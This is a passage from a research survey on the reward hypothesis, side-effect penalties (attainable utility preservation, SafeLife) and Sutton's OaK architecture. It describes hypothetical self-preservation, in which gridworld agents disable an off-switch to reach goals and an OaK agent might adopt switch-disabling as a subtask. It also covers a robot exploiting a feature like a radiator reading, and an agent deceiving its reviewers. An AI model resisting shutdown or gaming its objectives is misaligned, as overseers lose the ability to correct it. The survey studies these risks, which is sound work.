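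The two are still not fully consistent. Silver and colleagues write that in a long stream of experience, learning is impossible without intermediate feedback from reward. That is plausible for learning how to get reward, but the Critterbot learned thousands of predictions without any reward. Silver and colleagues also expect an agent to acquire knowledge when its environment requires it, whereas Sutton's robots learned a great deal that no task required. An agent with one fixed reward may need to know very little, so the two can be reconciled only if the world is so varied that even a single goal, such as keeping a battery charged, keeps producing new problems.

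### Objectives that conflict

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximizing a single reward could produce knowledge and learning. They object to representing an agent's goals with one number, because most real tasks involve conflicting objectives. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that a reward can be a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises are not the best choice under any set of weights.

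Suppose a taxi company scores each trip for safety and punctuality, and its self-driving car has three ways of driving:

| Way of driving | Safety | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

The company wants balanced driving. If the reward gives safety a weight of $w$ and punctuality a weight of $1-w$, balanced driving always earns 4. Cautious driving earns $10w$ and fast driving earns $10(1-w)$, and at least one of these is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights will make the car choose balanced driving.

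This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. At the end of each trip, the company could give the car the lower of its two scores as its reward. Balanced driving would earn 4, and the other two ways of driving would earn 0. The car would still be maximizing a single number, although someone would have to keep track of both scores until the trip was over. If the company cares only about its averages, it shouldn't want balanced driving, because a car that alternates between cautious and fast driving averages 5 on both scores.

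A strict order of priority, in which safety always comes first and punctuality only breaks ties, is harder for a single reward to express. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent this kind of preference. If the company gave safety a weight of 1,000 and punctuality a weight of 1, the car would still give up a thousandth of a point of safety for two points of punctuality.

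Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with a separate reward for each objective can adapt faster. While it pursues its current mix of objectives, it can learn how to do well under other mixes, and switch as soon as priorities change. They think an agent that observes a single reward can't readily do this. That is a fair criticism of an agent that learns only about its reward, but it is weaker against Sutton's design, because general value functions can predict safety and punctuality separately as long as the agent can sense both.

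Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less decisive. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the need for social contact. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the brain may weigh these drives on something like a common scale, but note that the weights keep changing, so that food matters more to a hungry animal. A single reward can allow for this if it depends on the state of the body. For example, the reward for eating could be the amount of food multiplied by the animal's hunger.

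Vamplew and colleagues worry most about safety. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects, to show how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. The agent might learn to use tools, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to a thought experiment about the dangers of AI, in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips.

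They propose instead that an agent learn a range of policies for different trade-offs between objectives. People would choose a policy, review what it did and adjust their choice. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, the agent could detect that it had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, then ask someone what to do or shut down. After an accident, it could also report which objective it had sacrificed and for the sake of which other.

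Separate objectives would make such reviews easier, but they would not protect anything the designers had left out. Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive the people reviewing it.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, leaving aside the number of objectives. A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the agent's current situation and action (and perhaps the next situation), not on what happened earlier.

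A small version of one of their examples has an agent walk through two rooms and press either the left or the right button in each. Its task is to press different buttons in the two rooms, in either order. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for the two buttons in the first room, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the discounted rewards in the second. Then

$(a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L) = (a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R)$

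The left side is the total return of the two correct ways to do the task, and the right side is the total return of the two incorrect ways. If the correct ways each earn 10, the incorrect ways together earn 20, so at least one incorrect way earns 10 or more. No choice of rewards can make both incorrect ways earn less than both correct ways.

The difficulty disappears if the agent can see which button it pressed before. Suppose a lamp in the second room is green after a left press and red after a right press. The two colors are different situations, so the designer can give a reward of 1 for pressing right under green or left under red. The task was impossible to express only because the reward couldn't depend on the past. Much the same is true of another example, in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

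Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method that, given a small, fully known environment and a task, either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on randomly generated tasks, each consisting of a set of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people want done, so we can't infer from these figures how often a real designer would meet the problem.

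Another of their results, which matters more in practice, is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment an agent will be in may therefore be unable to write one reward for the task, even if the task would be easy to express in any one environment.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since the world involves chance, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. Their theorem has five conditions, or axioms:

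| Axiom | What the preferences must satisfy | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other | Pursuing justice and mercy without being able to rank them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better | Earning as much as possible within a limit on expected accidents |
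| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety first at any price |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but cannot enlarge or reverse it | Pressing different buttons in two rooms |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that preferences satisfy them exactly when there is a utility $u$ whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. We can then reward each step by how much it changes the utility of the history so far, but that reward may depend on everything the agent has ever done.

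Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom to remove this dependence. Let $t$ be one step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that the step happens first and then $A$ follows. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. If one future is better than another by 10 and $\gamma(t)$ is 0.9, it must still be better by 9 when the same step comes before both. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ such that, for every history $h$,

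$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$

and higher expected utility always means a more preferred gamble. They have also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The equation has the same form as the relation between neighbouring squares in the corridor. The discount can change from step to step, as it can in a general value function, and the preferences themselves determine what it is.

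The two-button task violates the fifth axiom because the first press changes which second press is better. Pressing right in the second room is better after a left press in the first room, but worse after a right press.

Some goals that involve risk also depend on earlier events. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by a coin toss and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. An agent whose goal is the average minus three times the variance scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 by always choosing 1 and scores 1 by choosing the opposite, so it should choose the opposite. The better choice therefore depends on the coin toss, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the agent's situation includes it.

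Goals that violate only the fifth axiom are not a serious problem for Sutton, because the designer can let the reward depend on more of the past, as with the coloured lamp, and the agent still maximizes a single number. Bowling and colleagues also cover the case in which the designer holds the preferences, observes more than the agent does and sends it the reward. In that case, the agent doesn't need to be able to calculate the reward from its own sensations.

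A critic who rejects one of the first four axioms has a stronger case, because adding memory doesn't help. Many real rules take the form of a limit, such as earning as much as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents below a fixed level, and these can violate independence. Suppose the limit for a taxi is a 1% chance of an accident per day:

| Plan | Expected earnings | Chance of an accident |
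|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 6 | 1% |
| Drive fast | 10 | 2% |
| Toss a coin: drive normally or stay parked | 3 | 0.5% |
| Toss a coin: drive fast or stay parked | 5 | 1% |

Driving normally is better than driving fast, because driving fast exceeds the limit. With the coin toss, both plans respect the limit, so the plan that includes driving fast is better. The order reverses even though both plans have the same chance of staying parked, which violates independence.

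A defender can reply that this goal leads to odd behaviour. Once the coin has come up "drive", the taxi faces the original choice between driving normally and driving fast. If it applies the limit again, it will abandon its plan. This is a reason to doubt that the limit captures what the company ultimately cares about, though a company might still adopt such a limit because regulators can check it.

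Someone who always puts safety first rejects the continuity axiom. They would have to refuse even the smallest chance of a fatal accident in exchange for an extra ten dollars in fares. Few people live by this rule, since most will drive across town for a small saving, but it is coherent, and a designer might want a machine to follow it in a few areas. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped this axiom in 1953 and arrived at utilities with several dimensions, much like the separate rewards that Vamplew and colleagues want.

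Completeness may be the easiest axiom to reject. A person who can't say whether a little more justice is worth a little less mercy is not necessarily indifferent to the trade. If they were, a tiny improvement to either option would decide it, and often it doesn't. An agent still has to act, and it will behave as if it had some ranking, but that ranking need not be part of the goal.

Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the reward hypothesis. People often violate the axioms in everyday choices, but Bowling and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it is about goals and not how well people pursue them. They also exclude some of Abel and colleagues' tasks, such as preferring one of two policies that differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Goals here are about histories, and both policies lead to the same ones.

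Research has since moved on to particular kinds of goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what actually happens. An example of a modal task is never going anywhere the agent couldn't get back from.

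All these theorems are about whether a suitable reward exists. They don't make one easy to write down, or show whether an agent trained on it would come to pursue it. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar figure on "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". A designer can usually say what a robot should do but can't list everything it shouldn't damage on the way.

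### Using many value functions to correct a reward

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) addressed this problem with a large set of value functions. Their agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for any action that greatly changes its ability to achieve other goals. They reason that breaking a machine in a factory interferes with almost everything one might want to do there, including whatever the designers forgot to mention. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue other goals, the designers can correct the reward later.

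The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the return it could get under that reward if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acted as well as possible. In Horde's terms, each $Q_i$ belongs to a control demon with a random cumulant. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\dfrac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$

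The numerator measures how much the action changes what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing. The denominator scales this change, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The method uses knowledge about many goals to improve the reward for one, but the result is still a single number to maximize, so it doesn't conflict with the reward hypothesis.

In one of their gridworlds, a crate stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, with $Q$-values of 8 and 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the crate into the corner changes them to 2 and 9. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × (6 + 1)/18, or about 0.26. A step around the crate changes the values only to 7.9 and 9.9, for a penalty of about 0.007. The goal is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces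 that by 0.4%, so a slightly longer route around the crate is better.

In another gridworld, an off-switch will shut the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, but the designers want it to accept being shut down. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Disabling the switch now has a $Q$-value of 250, and doing nothing has a $Q$-value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is 0.67 × 1/249, or less than 0.003, which is too small to stop the agent from disabling the switch.

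Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent use a model to predict what would happen if it followed each action with several steps of doing nothing. If it disables the switch, it is still running after those steps and can attain 250, whereas otherwise it is off and can attain nothing. The penalty for disabling the switch is now about 0.67. Reaching the goal ends the run, which also removes everything the agent could attain and adds another penalty of 0.67. Disabling the switch and reaching the goal therefore gives a total of 1 − 0.67 − 0.67 = −0.34, so the agent does better to let itself be shut down.

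This example also shows why the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch is better able to achieve its auxiliary goals than one that is switched off, so if the formula penalized only losses, the agent could avoid shutdown without penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In addition to the crate and the off-switch, one had a person the agent might bump into, one had a pallet it should not interfere with, and one had a vase that it earned a reward for rescuing from a conveyor belt. They also tried versions with one part of the design changed:

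| Agent | Gridworlds it failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Full method | None |
| No imagined future steps | Off-switch |
| Penalty only for losses | Off-switch |
| Comparison with the starting situation | Off-switch, pallet |
| Comparison with never having acted at all | Vase |

In the vase example, a small design choice produced strange behaviour. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken. An agent that compares the world with that outcome is penalised for as long as the vase is intact, so it rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive to put the vase back.

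The agents normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough in the world with the crate. This supports the idea that an agent's abilities to reach different goals tend to rise and fall together. But the worlds were tiny, and the full method had a perfect model of each.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game with a larger world for studying side effects, and noted that methods of this kind needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It has billions of possible situations, and a small disturbance can spread in ways that are hard to foresee.

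Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents to build grey patterns or remove red ones. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which the reward ignored. To create the only auxiliary reward, they had the agent move at random and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the reward. Nobody had therefore told the agent that green patterns mattered.

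They compared the result with PPO, a standard learning method, trained on the ordinary reward alone:

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% |

It is surprising that a penalty could increase the ordinary reward, and Turner and colleagues suspect that it also happened to guide the agent's learning. A simpler agent that was penalized for every cell it changed had fewer side effects than theirs in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but it usually earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the simpler agent wandered and usually earned no reward. The advantage of attainable utility preservation is therefore clearest where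 the world changes on its own, which is also where it would be most useful.

The researchers tested the agents in the same environments they had trained in. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments, although the method still did better than PPO. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld results, and the researchers could not explain why. This makes it harder to predict how the method would behave in new environments.

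The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent ignores side effects, and if it is too large, the agent stops moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. It also allows any scoring function in place of the $Q$-values. A limit on the long-run rate is useful for minor harms such as scuffed walls, but less useful when a single occurrence would be a disaster.

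The method also assumes that the agent can safely do nothing, which is usually true of a robot standing in a factory but not of a car on a motorway. The auxiliary values measure only what the agent itself could achieve, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might affect distant parts of the world in ways these values don't reflect. If a factory robot polluted a river it would never need, its own options would stay the same, so it would receive no penalty no matter how much the pollution harmed people downstream.

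## Agents that set their own subtasks, from 2022

In the experiments on side effects, designers or a random generator supplied the agent's extra goals, as people had supplied the questions for Horde's demons. Sutton's current plan is to build an agent that sets its own goals. It would choose a feature of its situation that might be worth bringing about, learn a long action that achieves it, learn to predict what follows from that action, and plan with those predictions. His 2011 robots made thousands of predictions but could not plan with them.

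### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a plan for the following five to ten years, with twelve research steps towards a complete agent. The agent's ultimate goal is to maximize its total reward over time. It has no special training period, so it keeps learning and planning for as long as it runs.

The agent has policies, value functions, a transition model, and a perception component that condenses past experience into a description of the present situation. According to Sutton and colleagues, the main difference from the usual design is that this agent may have many policies and value functions, including some for quantities other than reward. Only the primary policy, which learns to maximize reward, sends actions to the world.

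General value functions come in at several points:

| Steps | What researchers are to build | Role of general value functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A learner that never stops learning and finds its own features | None yet |
| 3 | The same for predictions about a continuous stream of experience | They are what the agent learns |
| 4 and 6 | Agents that learn to act without a model | Predictions of reward guide the policy |
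| 5 | Predictions suited to an agent that never stops | They predict reward relative to its average |
| 7–9 | Planning, at first with models of single actions | Predictions of reward rate the imagined outcomes |
| 10 | Subtasks, options and planning with options | They define the subtasks and make up the transition model |
| 11 | OaK, which also replaces subtasks that prove useless | As in step 10, but the set keeps changing |
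| 12 | An agent that helps a person or another agent to decide | Their predictions go to the partner |

Step 5 replaces discounting with a comparison to the agent's average reward. Suppose an agent averages 2 units of reward per step, and one of its options yields 30 over ten steps. If the agent can predict the option's reward and duration, it can work out that the option yields 30 − 2 × 10 = 10 more than usual. Step 5 is also narrower than Horde, the 2011 work, whose demons could add up any signal. In Step 5 the signal is always reward, and only the value that the agent assigns to the end of the option varies.

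### Counting reward on the way to a subgoal

An agent could learn an immense number of options, but most would not help it plan. Researchers have usually narrowed the choice by setting a subtask that ignores the main reward, such as reaching a doorway or changing as many pixels as possible. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) include the main reward in the subtask.

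Their agent describes each situation $s$ by features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ and estimates its value as a weighted sum, $\hat v(s) = \sum_j w_j x_j(s)$. To solve the subtask for feature $i$, it looks for a policy and a stopping rule that maximize

$\mathbb{E}[\,R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}R_K + \gamma^{K-1} z^i(S_K)\,]$

where $K$ is the step on which it stops. The $R$ terms are the ordinary rewards along the way. The last term contains the stopping value:

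$z^i(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w^i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$

The quantity $z^i(s)$ is the agent's estimate of how good state $s$ is, plus a bonus if feature $i$ is high there. The bonus weight $\bar w^i$ is one of the largest values the ordinary weight $w_i$ takes over time. In Horde's terms, the subtask is a general value function with reward as its cumulant and $z^i$ as its terminal reward.

Suppose a delivery robot has a feature that is 1 when it faces an open lift and 0 otherwise. On most days it has nothing to take upstairs, and the feature's weight is 0.1. When there are parcels for upstairs, the weight rises to 5, so the robot uses 5 as the bonus weight. If everything else about the situation is worth 0.4, the robot estimates on an ordinary day that facing the open lift is worth 0.5. In the subtask, it is worth 0.5 + (5 − 0.1) = 5.4.

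The exaggeration lets the robot learn the way to the lift before it needs to go there. Without a bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing. If the weight never changed, the robot could learn it once, and planning would not have to revise it.

A small gridworld example shows how reward affects the route. A robot can reach a doorway in four steps, but the second and third steps cross a patch where each step gives a reward of −1. The way round takes eight steps, each with a reward of 0. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, all value estimates are still 0, and the bonus weight for the doorway is 1, the direct route is worth −0.9 − 0.81 + 0.9³ ≈ −0.98 and the way round is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so the robot learns to go round. If the subtask were just to reach the doorway quickly, the robot would learn to cross the patch.

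The robot's choice of route also depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of 10, the direct route is worth −1.71 + 7.29 = 5.58 and the way round is worth 4.78, so the robot crosses the patch. In this example, it switches to the direct route at a bonus weight of about 6.8.

### The comparison with subtasks that ignore reward

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld of two rooms joined by a doorway. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and each step in a field between the start and the doorway gives a reward of −1. The best route goes around the field and reaches the goal on the eighteenth step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, its discounted return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

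While moving at random, the agent learned, off-policy, both an option for reaching the doorway and a transition model of that option. The option went around the field. In the second room, close to the goal, it went to the goal instead of back to the doorway, because the real reward was worth more there than a delayed bonus. About 20,000 random steps were enough to learn a model that gave nearly the best results in planning.

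Planning with this option found good values much faster than planning with single actions alone. An option that took the shortest path through the field made planning slower than having no option. The planner had to consider five choices in each place instead of four, and the fifth was rarely part of a good route.

The main comparison used four rooms, with moves that went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. The researchers gave the planner four options from each of four methods:

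| Options | What the agent maximizes in learning them | Planning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Reward, plus a bonus for one of four doorways | Fastest |
| Shortest path | Speed in reaching one of the doorways | Second |
| Eigenoptions | Movement along broad directions, computed from how places connect | Third |
| Option-critic | The main reward, with no separate subtasks | Slowest |

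Planning with single actions alone started slower than planning with eigenoptions, but ended with slightly higher estimated values than any of the methods in the table. The advantage of the reward-respecting options was therefore speed. The final ranking may mean little, since some of the estimates were higher than the best value any agent could achieve.

The option-critic result is the most informative because that method also counts the main reward and still came last, so counting the main reward is not enough by itself to produce useful options. Its four options were seldom all distinct, and some looked random in most of the world. Sutton and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a separate stopping value. Option-critic also learns only about the places its own options tend to visit, while the planner used places from all over the map, and this mismatch explains some of its poor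 result.

The experiment's design also favoured the new method. The researchers chose the doorways themselves and laid out a field of penalties that reduces the reward for taking the shortest paths. They describe subtasks for attaining features as their most novel idea and "the most unproved".

Newer work supports using features as targets. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) point out that an option that aims at a complete situation works only in a narrow region, so the agent needs more and more options, eventually too many to handle. Their agent picks out a few relevant features for each subgoal. It explored quickly in three image-based worlds with rare rewards, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. But the agent's subgoals are a form of intrinsic motivation, so the result does not show that a subtask should also count the main reward.

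*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives a reason to discover options without using reward: where rewards are rare, methods that derive options from reward have nothing to learn from. The paper's agent, Wayfarer, describes situations without reward and uses reward only to determine how much each option is worth. The objection applies to part of Sutton's scheme. The bonus gives the agent a goal even before it has found any reward, but the scheme chooses features whose weights rise and fall, and those weights stay at zero until some reward arrives.

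### OaK step by step

OaK stands for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Sutton described the design as a cycle of five steps. The delivery robot could go through them like this:

1. **Build a feature.** The robot combines signals it already has, such as a gap in front of it and a lit panel beside the gap, into a new feature that is high when it faces an open lift.
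2. **Pose a subtask.** It ranks this feature as promising and sets itself the subtask of attaining it while still counting reward.
3. **Learn an option.** It learns to go to the lift, press the button, wait, and stop when the door opens.
4. **Learn a transition model of the option.** It learns that from the mail room the option takes 40 steps, costs 1 in battery charge, and ends in front of an open lift.
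5. **Plan with the model.** If being at the open lift is worth 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the option is worth −1 + 0.99⁴⁰ × 20 ≈ 12.4. A free route to something equally valuable that takes 60 steps is worth only 0.99⁶⁰ × 20 ≈ 10.9, so the robot takes the lift.

Features that summarize more of the world lead to options that cover longer stretches of time, and the agent can build new features from the ones it has. All five steps would run at once. In step 11 of the Alberta Plan, the agent also keeps assessing how useful everything is. If an option's model never helps in planning, the agent deletes the option and its subtask and tries a different feature.

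Working methods exist for some of this:

| Step | What works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Build a feature | Adding new random units to a network and keeping those that help | A reliable way to build features out of earlier features |
| Pose a subtask | The formula, once someone has chosen the features | A tested way for the agent to choose them |
| Learn an option | Off-policy learning in small gridworlds | Deep networks that can keep learning |
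| Learn a transition model | The same | The same |
| Plan | Planning with options in small gridworlds | A good way to choose which situations to think about |

Sutton and colleagues also ran the steps one after another, from subtask to planning, and supplied the starting features themselves. The agent never had to invent a feature or decide that a subtask was useless.

Their planning method also depends on the features, though less obviously, because the model predicts the average of each feature at the end of an option. Suppose an option ends half the time with the robot holding a key but facing no door, and half the time facing a door without the key. The model then predicts 0.5 for each feature. Averaging loses nothing if values are weighted sums of features. But if a key is worth something only at a door, and the agent multiplies the two features to get the value, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 =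 0.25 when the correct answer is 0. Sutton and colleagues suggest keeping weighted sums and adding features, such as one for holding a key while facing a door, which leaves even more for the first step to do.

### What is still missing

In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton said he has no large examples of OaK to show mainly because reliable continual learning is still lacking, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). A conventional deep network that learns continually from new experience tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Over time it can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Both are serious problems for an agent whose subtasks, options and models all depend on one another and never stop changing.

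In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and describes two remedies. One is to give each weight its own step size, which the agent also learns. If a weight stores something that has long been true, its step size might fall to 0.0001, so a new error barely changes it, while a weight that tracks current conditions might keep a step size of 0.1. The other remedy is continual backprop, which keeps adding units with random weights because ordinary training gradually uses up the network's initial variety.

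Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, adds in the same interview that these methods can't be applied to an existing model. The network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, so training has to start from scratch. Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two remedies into a much better form of continual deep learning within a couple of years.

Sutton goes further, telling the interviewers that nobody in the field has learned a model and then planned with it. That is wrong as stated, because MuZero learned the effects of its moves and planned with them. Javed immediately narrows the claim to abstractions the system has discovered itself. MuZero does not meet that standard, because its model predicted one move at a time.

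*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) comes closer. Its agent, AgentOWL, learns options together with an abstract model of what they do. But it starts from a goal someone gives it. If none of its options for that goal works well after enough practice, it asks a language model to suggest a subgoal to reach first. Much of the abstraction therefore comes from the human writing the language model was trained on, and Sutton wants to avoid relying on that source.

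On 19 July 2026 Sutton presented OaK at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that he admitted the design is complete in theory but nobody can build it yet. He thought general artificial intelligence might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

Six days earlier, he and Javed had announced a company to work on it. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton wrote that current deep learning methods are weak and inefficient and need "fundamentally new ideas". The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power used by a few light bulbs. Javed told Sequoia Capital that just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts with today's memory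 chips. He also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, which he thinks is why large laboratories won't pursue them.

Oak Lab is a for-profit company and was still raising money that month. Sutton told 金 that it complements his non-profit, Openmind Research Institute. He said the company will protect some of its technology with patents for a time, although he wants the knowledge to spread in the long run.

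### What ties a subtask to the main reward

胡 reports that Sutton wants the agent alone to define its subproblems. The designer would still choose the main reward, but not the many subgoals the agent pursues along the way. The designer might not understand these subgoals either, since a feature the agent tries to attain may be one unlabelled unit in a large network.

The design keeps these subtasks subordinate to the main task. The agent counts the main reward while it learns an option, so an option that loses a lot of reward along the way must make up for it with a high value when it stops. That stopping value also includes the agent's estimate of how good the situation is for the main task. A robot that reaches the open lift by knocking over a shelf of parcels would stop in a situation with a low estimated value.

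The strongest safeguard is that the agent uses the bonus when learning an option but not when deciding whether to follow it. When the agent plans, it adds the real reward that its model predicts to the ordinary estimated value of the state where the option ends. For example, with a bonus weight of 10, the robot learned to cross the patch of negative reward. Its model of that option predicts a loss of 1.71 on the way and doesn't include the bonus. If the doorway is really worth 1, the robot will plan to go round the patch instead.

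Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale. With a bonus weight of 100, their agent learned an option that took it straight through the field of penalties. But in the two-room world, planning with accurate models found the best policy even when the available option took the shortest path through the field, so a poor subtask slowed the agent's planning without changing its final behavior.

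Deleting useless subtasks would add another safeguard, but it is so far only a proposal. It would also work slowly, since an agent can't tell that an option is useless until it has planned with it for a while.

### How a subtask could steer behaviour

The safeguards depend on the value estimates. In the four-room world experiments, the models of the option-critic options were very accurate, but the value estimates were wrong in many places, which interfered with planning.

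Sutton and colleagues also found estimates above the highest possible value, and suggest that this happened because the planner picks the maximum. Suppose all the options are really worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The chance that at least one option is overestimated is 75% with two options and 99.9% with ten. If errors behave like this in an OaK agent, then the more subtasks it sets itself, the more often it will choose an option because of an error. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as the gridworld agents had only four options besides their single actions and nobody has measured how the problem grows with hundreds.

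Features could also mislead the agent in a way that the planner would not correct. A robot that works better when its battery is warm might learn a weight of 0.5 for a temperature feature that normally ranges from 0 to 1. It might then find that it can raise the reading to 10 by lying on a radiator. Its estimate of the feature's contribution would jump from at most 0.5 to 5, even though the reward would be no higher than before. Because the subtask and the planner use the same weighted sum, both would favour the radiator. This shortcut would be like the ones that attract agents to the delusion box, except that it would lie in the robot's own estimates.

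In this case, reward can still correct the mistake. The robot lies on the radiator, gets less reward than it predicted, and lowers the weight. How much harm it does before that depends on how soon the lower reward arrives and whether the damage is reversible. An agent that rarely gets rewards could pursue a worthless feature for a long time. No experiment on reward-respecting subtasks has tested this, because the features in the gridworlds only marked which square the agent was in, and the agent couldn't increase their values further.

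Combining options may cause trouble even if each one is sound. The Alberta Plan proposes an "option keyboard", on which the agent can play several options at once, like the notes of a chord. In one version, the agent learns each option separately and then blends them in a fixed way. If one option steers a robot to the left of a hole and another steers it to the right, averaging the two takes the robot into the hole. The agent would also learn a model of the chord, so it could avoid the chord once it had some experience of its effects. In the other version, the agent learns the chord from the beginning as a new subtask that counts the usual rewards, which should avoid the problem.

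A subtask may also be harmful even though it serves the reward perfectly. In the gridworld from the research on side effects, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. An OaK agent with a feature for "the switch is disabled" would find that reward follows only when this feature is high. It would have good reason to set itself the subtask of disabling the switch, learn an option for it, and keep the option because it helps in planning. The option might also work on similar switches elsewhere.

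Nobody has run this experiment with an OaK agent, but the conclusion follows from the formula even if the features and values are correct. All the safeguards test whether a subtask helps the agent get reward, and this subtask does. The agent would drop it only if the designers had included a penalty for disabling the switch in the reward, or had stopped the agent from planning with options of that kind.

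## What goals reward training produces, from 2022

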